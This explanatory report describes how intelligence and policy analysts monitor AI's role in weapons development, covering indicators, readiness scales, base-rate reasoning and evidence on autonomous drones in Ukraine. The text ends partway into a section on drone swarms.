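# How analysts watch artificial intelligence for signs of weapons development

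## What weapons-threat scanners do and why AI is hard to watch

Governments employ analysts to look for new weapons and warn officials while there is still time to prevent or prepare for them. The analysts study scientific papers, patents, purchasing records and satellite images, and those in intelligence agencies also read secret reports. For decades they looked mostly for large, physical things such as missiles, reactors and chemical plants. They now watch AI too, because it can help people design weapons and can become part of a weapon, for instance as the software that steers a drone towards its target.

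On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that MI6 is tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. The Associated Press reported that she was referring to rogue actors who may use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy (*British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). She also described technological change as "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat", according to the official transcript (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). These were her second public remarks as chief, according to The Straits Times (*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril*, 2026).

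The speech is weak evidence about actual weapons, because Metreweli spoke of what rogue actors may do and the Associated Press account includes no specific case, group or country. It is better evidence of what a large intelligence service now thinks is worth its officers' time.

On 18 March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the U.S. intelligence agencies, released the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, a report Congress requires by law (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). In it, the agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They add that it could help with designing weapons, with cyber operations and with making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, meaning able to carry out tasks such as navigating without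 a person directing each step.

A few pages later, the agencies turn to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. They judge that adversary states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes, and that Russian scientists are still developing new capabilities of this kind. They list bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing as advances that could lead to novel biological threats. AI does not appear in the WMD pages. However, the agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and weapons applications, make it harder for them to detect a weapons effort or see how far it has progressed. This difficulty applies to AI as well.

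So a reader who wants the American view on AI and WMD has to combine two parts of the document. Defense One (2026) notes that AI is far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, but is usually treated as an influence on every other threat rather than as a threat of its own. According to Defense One, the 2024 edition raised the hypothetical development of new chemical weapons. The 2026 edition has only the broader phrase "weapons and systems design". The agencies may still be worried about chemical weapons, since they offer policymakers further information in a classified setting.

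### Scanning, watching, assessing and warning

Officials often call all of this work "horizon scanning", but it includes at least four activities, and they have different users.

| Activity | What it is | Who mostly uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | A systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later, including ones nobody asked about | Strategy and research-planning staff |
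| Technology watch | Continuous tracking of a technology already judged important | Specialists on a weapon type, export-control officials |
| Technology assessment | A study of what a technology can do, how mature it is and what would follow from its use | Ministries that fund or regulate it, treaty negotiators |
| Warning | A judgement, delivered in time to act on, that an adversary's capabilities or intentions are changing | Heads of government, ministers, military commanders |

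Suppose a scanner finds a few papers in which researchers use a trained model to propose new proteins. The scanner writes half a page on why the papers might matter, though nobody had asked about proteins. Most such notes lead to no further work, but if the office decides that this one matters, a specialist starts a technology watch and follows each new model, the laboratories that build it and how well its designs work. If a ministry later asks which steps in making a biological weapon such a tool would shorten and which it would leave as hard as before, analysts write an assessment. They issue a warning only when there is evidence about a particular government or group.

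Most of the published writing on method comes from civilian policy. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, treats scanning as one part of foresight, the wider practice of thinking about the future in order to make better decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, similarly describes strategic foresight in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures", which typically includes scanning for signs of change. Robinson and Doherty (2025), in the OECD primer *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance*, distinguish scanning from technology assessment, which experts or members of the public may carry out.

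In the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, analysts begin by collecting weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous signs, from patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI, among other sources. They then apply structured techniques. One is the futures wheel, a diagram in which a group writes down the direct consequences of an event, then the consequences of those. Another is cross-impact analysis, in which the group estimates how far one development would make another more or less likely. The order matters because signals from the first step have not yet been analysed. A minister who reads such a signal as a warning will overreact, and a minister who has seen many of them come to nothing may ignore a real warning.

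### Who does the work

Intelligence agencies have the widest access to information, combining published science with agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite images, but they are also the most restricted in what they can disclose. The American agencies say they provide early warnings and indicators of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists their readers as the President, the Cabinet, policymakers and members of the armed forces. Defence research bodies, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, employ scientists who can test claims about a technology. NATO's Science and Technology Organization ranks emerging technologies for the alliance's planners.

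The United Nations works from public sources and on behalf of all its members. *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), an updated survey that the General Assembly requested from the Secretary-General, covers seven fields relevant to weapons, from AI and autonomy to materials. On AI, the Secretary-General writes that "some States" have already tested or fielded swarms, uncrewed systems that navigate by themselves, and systems that sort surveillance data, but he does not name those states. The Secretary-General is unlikely to accuse individual members in a report requested by the whole General Assembly, so readers who want names have to go to national agencies, which have their own reasons for choosing whom to name.

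Independent institutes, such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), do some of the monitoring. According to its *Emerging military and security technologies*, SIPRI follows developments in AI, autonomous weapons, 3D printing, space technology, biotechnology and cyberwarfare. Its researchers study how these could fuel or reduce conflicts, and whether existing rules are adequate. They write for policymakers and bring together experts from governments, companies and different regions, so their work is closer to assessment than to warning.

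The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, the widest survey of scanning itself, reviewed 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Some came from single government units and others from international initiatives. Their methods also varied, and some scanners now use AI for part of the analysis. The OECD found that scanners have trouble interpreting early signals, and it called for robust standards and more international collaboration. *Scan of scans*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, gathered 64 of the recent scans and helped to sort active scanners into types.

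This evidence has limits for weapons work, because the review's purpose is to inform science and innovation policy and Fraunhofer ISI collected only public scans, which leaves out classified ones. But the weapons field also lacks common standards. The American agencies look mainly at the coming year and grade their judgements with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly". The Secretary-General sets no such period and mostly writes that things "may" or "could" happen. On biology, the public UN text is more specific about AI, since it names protein-design tools and language models while the American text refers to "bioinformatics". These are differences in house style, and they don't show that the UN is more worried or that the Americans are less sure.

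### Capability and intent

Capability is what a state or group could do with the knowledge, people, materials and equipment it has. Intent is what it wants or has decided to do. The two need different evidence, and the American assessment of Iran contains an example of each. The agencies write that before the US and Israeli military campaign of early 2026, Iran had space-launch vehicles from which it could develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". That is a judgement of capability that leaves intent open. On biological weapons, they write that Iran "had not abandoned its intention" to do offensive research, a judgement of intent that doesn't cover how far any work had advanced.

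Dual use is older than AI. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit shares much of its technology with one that can carry a warhead to another continent, and analysts have argued over space rocket programmes since the first ones began.

What an analyst must establish also depends on the law. Treaties ban the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical and biological weapons, so proof of a programme to make either is proof of a violation. Autonomous weapons are not WMD in the usual sense, and governments were still discussing what an agreement on them might contain when the United Nations surveyed the field in July 2025. Much of the work on them is legal and some of it is advertised, so analysts are usually trying to find out how much a system can do without a person rather than whether it exists.

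### Why AI is harder to follow than a missile

Nobody can count AI's contribution to weapons design the way analysts count missiles. A long-range missile has to fly before its builders can rely on it, and other governments can detect the flight. Enriching uranium takes many gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the proportion of uranium usable in a reactor or a bomb, along with power, specialised parts and a building to house them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment uses evidence of this kind throughout. The agencies infer North Korea's commitment to a larger nuclear arsenal from the pace of its flight tests and the enrichment capabilities it has publicised. They put the number of missiles that threaten the United States at more than 3,000 today and project more than 16,000 by 2035.

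AI is hard to watch partly because it is general-purpose. A hall full of centrifuges has few possible uses, while a protein-design model has many, nearly all of them harmless. The United Nations report says that AI has improved the analysis of biological data and sped up drug discovery, but that the same class of design tools may let someone develop agents that evade export controls. An analyst who learns that an institute has such a tool learns almost nothing about whether it is developing weapons, because most modern biology departments could have one.

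AI also differs from earlier weapons technologies in who owns it. States ran the major missile and nuclear programmes, so watching the state was enough. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and they know more than any government about what those models can do and who is using them. That explains Metreweli's remark that "we're with the labs", and why she urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing. By mid-2025, companies and several national AI safety institutes had begun preliminary assessments of the risks that language models pose to international security. Some developers also publish reports on misuse. These measures help a government whose companies cooperate, but they help much less with a laboratory in an unfriendly country, which has little reason to give MI6 access.

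AI is also hard to watch because a trained model is a file that can be copied. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it privately. No physical shipment passes through customs, and the developer has no record of what a user later does with a private copy. Metreweli said, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." Hardware is easier to watch, because training the largest models takes advanced chips, and the American agencies point out that only a few regions develop and manufacture them. Analysts can therefore learn a good deal about who is able to build a leading model but rather little about who has a copy of one.

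AI also changes faster than the reports about it. The agencies closed their assessment to new information on 14 March 2026, nearly nine months before the Doha speech, in which Metreweli talked of "unprecedented leaps" in capability. The agencies write that both sides in Ukraine have devised new measures and countermeasures with remotely operated and autonomous weapons within weeks. A yearly report suits a missile programme that takes a decade, but a statement that AI cannot yet do some task may be out of date before the next edition, so the analyst needs to give the date and name the model.

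There is a good case that AI-assisted weapons work is easier to detect than all this suggests. Someone with a design still has to obtain materials, make the agent or build the drone, test it and find a way to deliver it, and those steps leave much the same traces as before. AI can also help analysts, and the Secretary-General mentions pattern recognition and anomaly detection as ways to identify and monitor nuclear facilities. But he also says that laboratories hosted in the cloud let people run experiments remotely, and that AI may reduce the training that biological weapons work requires. A programme that needs fewer experts and less equipment of its own would give analysts fewer recruits and purchases to notice. How much of this evidence would disappear is still a matter of judgement, and neither the American agencies nor the UN gives a figure.

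## Choosing signs worth watching

"AI is advancing" is a poor warning sign, because it would be just as true if nobody were using AI to build weapons. Analysts need indicators, which are observable events or measurements, chosen in advance, that would each change their estimate. Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a set of training slides, defines indicators more strictly as a set of conditions, facts or events "whose joint occurrence would be very unlikely" unless the suspected thing were happening. Analysts choose indicators in advance because almost any large body of evidence contains something that fits a suspicion, and a person who starts from the evidence will tend to find it.

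### From a technology to an indicator

Suppose an office wants early warning that an armed group could use small drones to hit moving vehicles even after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. An analyst can turn that worry into a list of indicators in five steps.

1. Name the weapon or military task. Here it is hitting a moving vehicle without a radio link. "Drone AI" would be too broad, since it also covers crop spraying and film-making.
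2. List the steps needed to achieve it. The group has to obtain drones and explosives, reach the area, recognise the vehicle, follow it, and do all this often enough to matter in a battle.
3. Find the step that holds the group back. Shops sell small drones, so the likeliest obstacle is recognising and following the vehicle once the operator can no longer see the video.
4. Ask whether AI removes that obstacle. Image-recognition software may do so, if it runs on a computer light enough for the drone to carry and still works in dust and poor light.
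5. Name what an outsider would see. The group might buy small onboard computers, recruit people to label pictures of military vehicles, or fly tests near jamming equipment. Wreckage might also contain the software.

When AI removes one obstacle, the next-hardest step holds the group back. In this example, that step might be producing enough drones, so the analyst would then need signs of production rather than of software. Analysts therefore need to revise their list of indicators whenever the answer to the fourth question changes.

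Nuclear inspectors have worked in a similar way since the late 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reference work, the Physical Model, that describes every step in producing nuclear material and the equipment, materials and techniques that point to each. Reed and Feldman (2021) call it "encyclopedic" in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*. Inspectors use it to map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. According to Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, inspectors first gather what they know about the state's nuclear work and draw the plausible routes. They then judge whether the state could carry out each step and how long the whole route would take. They count a route as plausible if the state could technically obtain one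 "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, within five years.

Physics allows only so many ways to make nuclear material, so the IAEA's list of them stays useful for decades. Analysts of AI lack this advantage because the steps to build a weapon that depends on software may change in a year.

### Which capabilities deserve concern

An office can't work through these steps for every possible weapon, so it must choose which ones deserve the effort. Participants in a workshop at the U.S. National Defense University, which educates senior officers and officials, defined an emerging threat by four conditions: a capability that could do harm, a vulnerability it could exploit, actors able to use it, and damage that defenders can't easily prevent or limit. The definition does not include intent. A new AI model that proposes toxic molecules meets the first condition at most.

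The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) has a more detailed scheme, with four factors. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, developed it after the U.S. Department of Defense asked how worried it should be about synthetic biology, the deliberate design and modification of living things.

| Factor | What the committee considered | What raises concern |
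|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, rate of development, barriers, combination with other technologies | Few technical barriers |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, number of casualties, predictability of results | Reliable harm without much testing |
| Requirements of actors | Expertise, resources, size of the organisation needed | A small team with ordinary equipment could do it |
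| Potential for mitigation | Ability to prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and manage its consequences | Defenders would notice late or have no countermeasure |

A National Academies committee first listed technologies, then decided to assess capabilities instead. It explained that a technology is not inherently harmful and that it usually takes several together to create a capability worth worrying about. The same distinction helps with AI. A protein-design model is a technology, while making a known toxin with half the staff is a capability, and an analyst can ask which steps the model shortens.

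The committee did not score or weight the factors, because they overlap. For example, a technology that is easy to use also demands less expertise, so a points system would count the same fact twice. Instead, the members discussed each capability and then ranked all the capabilities against one another. This is a reasonable choice, but if another committee produced a different ranking, a reader would have trouble finding the judgement on which the two committees disagreed. The committee also left out what particular actors want and can do, since assessing that would probably have required classified information.

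The most useful part of the study for choosing indicators is a table that pairs each capability's bottlenecks with developments to monitor. The committee also marked the developments that commercial demand is likely to drive. Those bottlenecks may disappear without any weapons programme working on them, so progress on them is some evidence of what has become possible but very little evidence of who is doing it.

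A second committee applied this thinking to AI in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It recommended an "if-then" strategy: if someone collects a certain dataset, watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appears, watch for a certain output. The committee put data first because models need data to learn from. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had measured and placed in a public database. Anyone watching the database could have seen that such a model was becoming feasible. By the same reasoning, the committee wanted officials to reassess the risk if good data linking viruses' genetic sequences to their spread became available.

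Data is an early but ambiguous sign. Vaccine researchers want the same datasets, and a developer may find a way to train a model with less data than the committee expected. The committee therefore recommended judging data and AI capabilities together with all four factors from 2018. Its findings about what AI tools could do date from March 2025 and need checking again.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

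Actors with good data, a good design and the right equipment may still fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A recipe may tell a cook to knead dough until it feels right, but the cook can learn what that feels like only through practice.

The National Defense University workshop used poliovirus to explain tacit knowledge. In 2002, virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus in a laboratory, starting from its published genetic sequence. The experiment also depended on hands-on skills that the team had built up over years of working with the virus. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, interviewed one of the team, Aniko Paul, in February 2006 and drew attention to these skills. The published paper showed that the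 team could make the virus, but it was much weaker evidence that a stranger with the sequence could do the same.

The National Academies' 2018 study cites Vogel's interview in its introduction. Yet the committee placed re-creating known disease-causing viruses among its three highest concerns, because it judged that the technology and knowledge were readily available to many actors. This seems to conflict with the lesson of the workshop. Part of the explanation is that the committee ranked capabilities against one another, and re-creating a virus may be hard but still much easier than inventing one. Tools had also improved in the sixteen years since the poliovirus experiment. The committee still listed a bottleneck for viruses, getting a synthesised genome to produce live virus, and wanted officials to watch for demonstrations of that step.

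The poliovirus case suggests looking closely at who performs a demonstration. An analyst learns little when a laboratory with decades of experience succeeds again. But if newcomers succeed with only written instructions and an AI model, the barrier has probably fallen, and the analyst should revise the estimate for many other groups too. The National Academies' questions for future assessors include whether the work requires hands-on training and tacit knowledge, and whether it would require contact with legitimate researchers. Both requirements produce signs an outsider can look for, such as the hiring of experienced staff or long training visits to another laboratory.

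AI could weaken this barrier by answering a novice's questions during the work, though only trials that compare people working with and without AI can measure the effect. AI design tools do less to weaken it. The National Academies found in 2025 that such tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product, although automated laboratories might in future.

### Placing a sign between idea and weapon

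A research paper on a weapon and a successful field test of it may be ten years apart, so analysts need a way to say how far along the development behind a sign is. Many use the technology readiness level (TRL), which rates a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and it took formal shape in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the U.S. Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes level 1 as preliminary research on a basic concept, level 4 as roughly the stage of laboratory demonstrations, and level 9 as successful operation in the intended environment.

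Analysts most often go wrong on the steps in between. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Levels in the DoD*, level 6 means that developers have tested a representative prototype in a relevant environment, which may still be a high-fidelity laboratory. At level 7, they must demonstrate it in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. A video of a drone following a car around an empty test range might support level 6, but it wouldn't support level 7 if the real task involves jamming, smoke and other vehicles.

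The systems-engineering "V", a V-shaped diagram of how a complex system is developed, is a second way to place a sign. In Jama Software's *Systems Engineering Process*, the left side runs down from what users need, through requirements for the whole system and specifications for its parts, to the documents people build from. The right side runs up from tests of single parts to tests of the complete system. A history of the diagram on O'Reilly, an online library of technical books, suggests that it emerged in the 1960s from more than one source. In 1979 the software engineer Barry Boehm used it to stress the difference between verification, checking that a product meets its specification, and validation, checking that it does what its users need.

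The two tools fit together roughly as follows for the drone in the earlier example.

| Stage | TRL | Place on the V | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1–3 | Before the V begins | Papers on recognising vehicles from the air |
| Requirements and design | No fixed level | Left side | A tender for drones that work under jamming |
| Tests of components | 4–5 | Lower right | Trials of a camera and computer on the ground |
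| Tests of a prototype | 6–7 | Upper right | Flights at a range, then in field conditions |
| Finished system | 8–9 | Top right and beyond | Acceptance tests, training of units, use in combat |

The second row shows why the TRL scale isn't enough. A tender can appear when the technology is at level 3 or level 8, so it reveals almost nothing about maturity, but it shows that somebody wants the weapon and may pay for it. The V also lets an analyst reason from one side to the other. Engineers normally test a system against a requirement, so if they repeatedly fly a drone beside a jammer, they probably have a requirement to resist jamming, even if no outsider has seen it.

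AI mostly speeds up work on the left side and at the bottom of the V, where people design and write software. Simulation can replace some tests on the right side, but a commander who has to rely on a weapon will usually want to see it work. So a rush of new designs may not bring fielded weapons any closer, and tests often deserve more of an analyst's time than designs.

TRLs also don't indicate difficulty, as Schendt (2022) warns in *Using TRLs to Predict the Future*. One project may move from level 6 to 7 in a few months while another never manages it, so an analyst can't turn a level into a date by assuming that each step takes a year. Schendt writes that the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration uses TRLs in its weapons programmes and reassesses them at major milestones. Its assessors can question the engineers and read the test results. Analysts studying a foreign programme usually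 can't, so they should give a range, such as "between 4 and 6", with the evidence for each end.

A high readiness level also doesn't guarantee that anyone will field the technology. Defense Acquisition (2025) reports that a U.S. defence office found that technologies with high levels could still lack a funded requirement or prove impractical for their intended users. It also reports that one team told the office that the companion scale for manufacturing readiness did not suit a project made mostly of software, because developers now revise software continually instead of finishing a design and then producing it. Analysts should always give the level for a named use, because a model that millions of people use in civilian life may be at level 9 for that purpose and level 4 for guiding a missile.

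The Pentagon also had no comparable scale for whether people can work with a technology until August 2025, when it announced a standard for Human Readiness Levels. This could matter a great deal for human-machine teaming, in which people and partly autonomous systems divide a military task and adjust to each other. For example, six drones may each pass all their technical tests and still overload the soldier who has to supervise them.

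A list that contains only the signs of a finished plant is nearly useless for early warning. Reed and Feldman write that the IAEA's Physical Model concentrates on plants already running at industrial scale, and they propose reorganising it to cover the periods before and after operation as well. One of their examples is a filament winding machine, which can make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors would not expect to find one in a working enrichment plant, because it is used at an earlier stage.

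### How much a sign should change the estimate

Once analysts have a list of signs, they have to decide how much weight to give each one. The IAEA rates the indicators in the Physical Model as strong, medium or weak. Renda and colleagues define a strong indicator as one that is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, so it is present whenever the activity is and never otherwise. A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Reed and Feldman describe the ratings more loosely, as a measure of how specific a sign is to one step.

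The stricter definition has no category for a sign that appears in only some programmes but hardly ever anywhere else, though such a sign can be very valuable. Reed and Feldman want to add two ratings, one for how necessary an item is to a step and one for how relevant it is to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, for instance, has several uses in the nuclear industry, so it doesn't identify a particular process, but inspectors would always want to know about it.

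Numbers make the differences clearer. The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Imagine 200 biology laboratories, of which 2 do weapons work. The base rate, the share of all cases examined that really are weapons work, is therefore 1%. Analysts watch for two signs:

- The laboratory has a large protein-design team. This is true of 90% of the laboratories that do weapons work and 10% of the rest.
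- The laboratory has suddenly stopped publishing on a subject. This is true of 50% of the laboratories that do weapons work and 0.5% of the rest.

The diagnostic value of a sign is how many times as often it appears when a weapons programme exists as when one does not. It is 9 for the design team (90 divided by 10) and 100 for the silence (50 divided by 0.5). The table below contains fractions because it gives the average number of laboratories that would show each sign.

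| Sign | Weapons laboratories (of 2) | Other laboratories (of 198) | Chance that a flagged laboratory does weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design team | 1.8 | 19.8 | About 8% |
| Silence | 1.0 | 0.99 | About 50% |
| Both, if independent | 0.9 | 0.099 | About 90% |
| Both, with a shared cause | 0.9 | 0.99 | About 48% |

The design team, in the first row, appears in nearly every weapons laboratory, yet 11 out of 12 laboratories that have one are harmless, because there are so many harmless laboratories. Psychologists call the mistake of overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. Bar-Hillel (1977) studied it in research sponsored by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and described it as one of the more potent errors of judgement that her research group had found.

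The calculation is easier with odds. Before any sign appears, the odds that a laboratory does weapons work are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. An analyst multiplies these odds by the diagnostic value of each sign. Multiplying by 9 for the design team gives 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%. If the laboratory has also gone silent, multiplying again by 100 gives 900 to 99, a chance of about 90%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. Here, that means harmless laboratories with a design team are no more likely to go silent than harmless laboratories without one, and the same is true among weapons laboratories. This assumption could fail. For example, a drug company might pay a university laboratory to develop a medicine, hire a design team for it and forbid its scientists to publish until the patents are secure, so that one contract produces both signs.

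If such contracts explained every harmless case of silence, all of the silent but harmless laboratories (0.99 of them) would have a design team, instead of a tenth of them. The chance that a laboratory with both signs does weapons work would then fall from about 90% to about 48%, slightly less than for silence alone. If only half of the silent but harmless laboratories had a design team, the chance would be about 65%. An analyst who found both signs and reported 90% would have counted one commercial contract as two pieces of evidence.

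Before combining signs, analysts should ask what innocent event could produce them together, then look for evidence of that event. They can also model the connections, for example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with probabilities for how each depends on others. Researchers at PNNL, a U.S. government laboratory, built one to estimate how likely a state is to seek nuclear weapons. It combines technical factors, such as nuclear capability, with social ones, such as leadership and domestic security. Such a network can represent a shared cause only if its builders have thought of it.

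The absence of a sign is evidence too. In the example, a laboratory without a design team has about a 0.1% chance of doing weapons work, down from 1%. Checking for a design team is therefore more useful for ruling laboratories out than for accusing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) proposed a framework for judging nuclear programmes that likewise considers which activities and equipment are present or absent, separately and in combination.

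In practice, analysts rarely know these percentages. Half a per cent of the 198 harmless laboratories is about one laboratory. If the true figure were two, the chance that a silent laboratory is a weapons laboratory would drop from 50% to about 34%. The base rate is just as uncertain. With 2 weapons laboratories among 2,000 instead of 200, a laboratory showing both signs would have only about a 47% chance of being a weapons laboratory, even if the signs were fully independent. The rate among harmless laboratories is easier to estimate, because nearly all laboratories are harmless and analysts can count how many show a sign. To estimate the rate among weapons laboratories, they have only a few past programmes to study, mostly ones that somebody discovered.

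Those rates also change once a programme learns what analysts are watching. Renda and colleagues list ways states hide nuclear work, adapted from a study of chemical and biological programmes. They include managing what scientists publish, claiming legitimate uses and spreading purchases across several suppliers. If the weapons laboratories in the example kept publishing harmless papers, so that only 5% of them went silent instead of 50%, the chance that a silent laboratory was a weapons laboratory would fall from about 50% to 9%.

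## Autonomy, human-machine teaming and targeting software

Developers of autonomous weapons are more likely to exaggerate what their weapons can do than to hide it. A company can win orders, and a government can frighten its neighbours, if people believe that its drones can fight by themselves. Analysts therefore have to check such claims separately for each task the drone is said to perform by itself.

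A vehicle without a crew is not necessarily autonomous. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. That number is good evidence that Ukraine relies on robots, but it doesn't show whether they are autonomous. In an all-robot operation near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, soldiers steered the ground robots by remote control.

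### Who makes which decision

Analysts usually describe autonomy by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself, but someone supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

In the American examples given by *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), a person is in the loop of the army's system for directing artillery, and on the loop of Patriot air-defence missiles and the rapid-firing guns that protect ships. Navies have had guns that can fire by themselves for decades, because an incoming missile leaves people too little time to deliberate. AI could allow such weapons to be used in more confusing places than the open sea, such as a road with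 both army trucks and buses on it.

A single autonomy label for a whole weapon can mislead. A drone may navigate to an area by itself, attack a target its operator chooses, and steer itself through the final seconds. Analysts learn more if they record the level of autonomy for each function separately, and they watch five functions in particular.

| Function | Weak signs | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|
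| Navigation without satellite signals | A paper on matching camera images to maps | Long flights under jamming, again and again; the same equipment in many wrecks |
| Guidance in the last few hundred metres | An edited video of one strike | Fewer drones used per target; guidance fitted as standard to mass-produced drones |
| Swarm coordination | An animation, or a mock-up at an arms fair | One operator controlling more vehicles; a group that carries on after losing members |
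| Crewed aircraft directing uncrewed ones | A parade, or a formation flight | Pilots giving orders in repeated trials; new units, training and doctrine; large orders |
| Software that finds targets or advises commanders | A product demonstration, or a new office | Staff using it in exercises; new rules on who approves an attack; less time between sighting and strike |

The signs on the right are stronger mainly because they are expensive. An armed force may pay for one demonstration of a system that doesn't work, but it is less likely to retrain its pilots for one.

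### Finding the way without satellites

Satellite navigation signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. A drone can navigate without them by using a camera and stored images of the terrain. Its software finds the stored image that best matches the view below and uses it to work out where the drone is. Between matches, motion sensors estimate how far the drone has travelled, and the error grows until the next match corrects it. The method works badly over water, fresh snow or ground that shelling has changed since the images were taken.

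In October 2026, the Ukrainian defence-technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia was equipping its Geran long-range attack drones with image-based navigation that uses Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Beskrestnov advises one side in the war, but he also monitors Russian drone signals near the front, and Ukrainian engineers can check his claims against wreckage. If they found the same camera and stored images in dozens of crashed Gerans, that would be strong evidence of image-based navigation. It would not show that the drones choose their own targets, because a drone can navigate by itself to a building that a person chose before launch.

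### The last few hundred metres

Radio control often fails near the target, where jammers are concentrated and a low-flying drone may drop behind a hill. Terminal guidance guides the drone through this last stretch. The operator still chooses the target, flying the drone until the target is in view and then marking it on a screen. Software then follows that patch of the image from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the operator's signal is lost.

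The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, has simple targeting software. It follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. All the variants in mass production have some AI function of this kind. A basic Molniya cost about $300 at first, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated drone, costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. This heavy use is good evidence that the Molniya is useful, but weaker evidence about its guidance, since the low price alone might explain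 its popularity.

An earlier CSIS study by Bondar estimated that AI-equipped drones in Ukraine could often succeed with one or two per target instead of eight or nine, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). If each drone hits or misses independently, the average number needed is one divided by the chance of a hit, so the estimate implies that this chance rose from about 11–13% to between 50% and 100%. The range is wide, and Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government, but the measure is good because anyone with a unit's records of drones launched and vehicles hit could check it.

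The technology has also spread to longer-range drones. Trench Art, a website on the war, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and to 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing ones. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, names several drones with terminal guidance that operate more than 100 kilometres behind the front line.

None of this has removed the need for a pilot. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator to identify the target and generally needed some radio contact. A year later, according to the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand, and neural networks steered only the last part of the flight. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but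 Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy", which is useful because it prompts listeners to ask which task is autonomous.

Manufacturers tend to claim more. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the Lancet, says it hit the Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that the Lancet had steered itself in the final phase. In the footage, it manoeuvred more like a weapon under human control.

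A Lancet operator gave a more informative account in an interview, where he described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses in civilian drones to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure, and concluded that the two probably share an architecture. The similar name is a good lead, but someone would have to examine the software in a captured Lancet to know whether they do.

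### Swarms

In a drone swarm, the drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves, so if one crashes, another can take over its task. Swarms appeal to militaries because one person can use many drones. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm, so an analyst watching a demonstration should count the operators, including any who are off camera.

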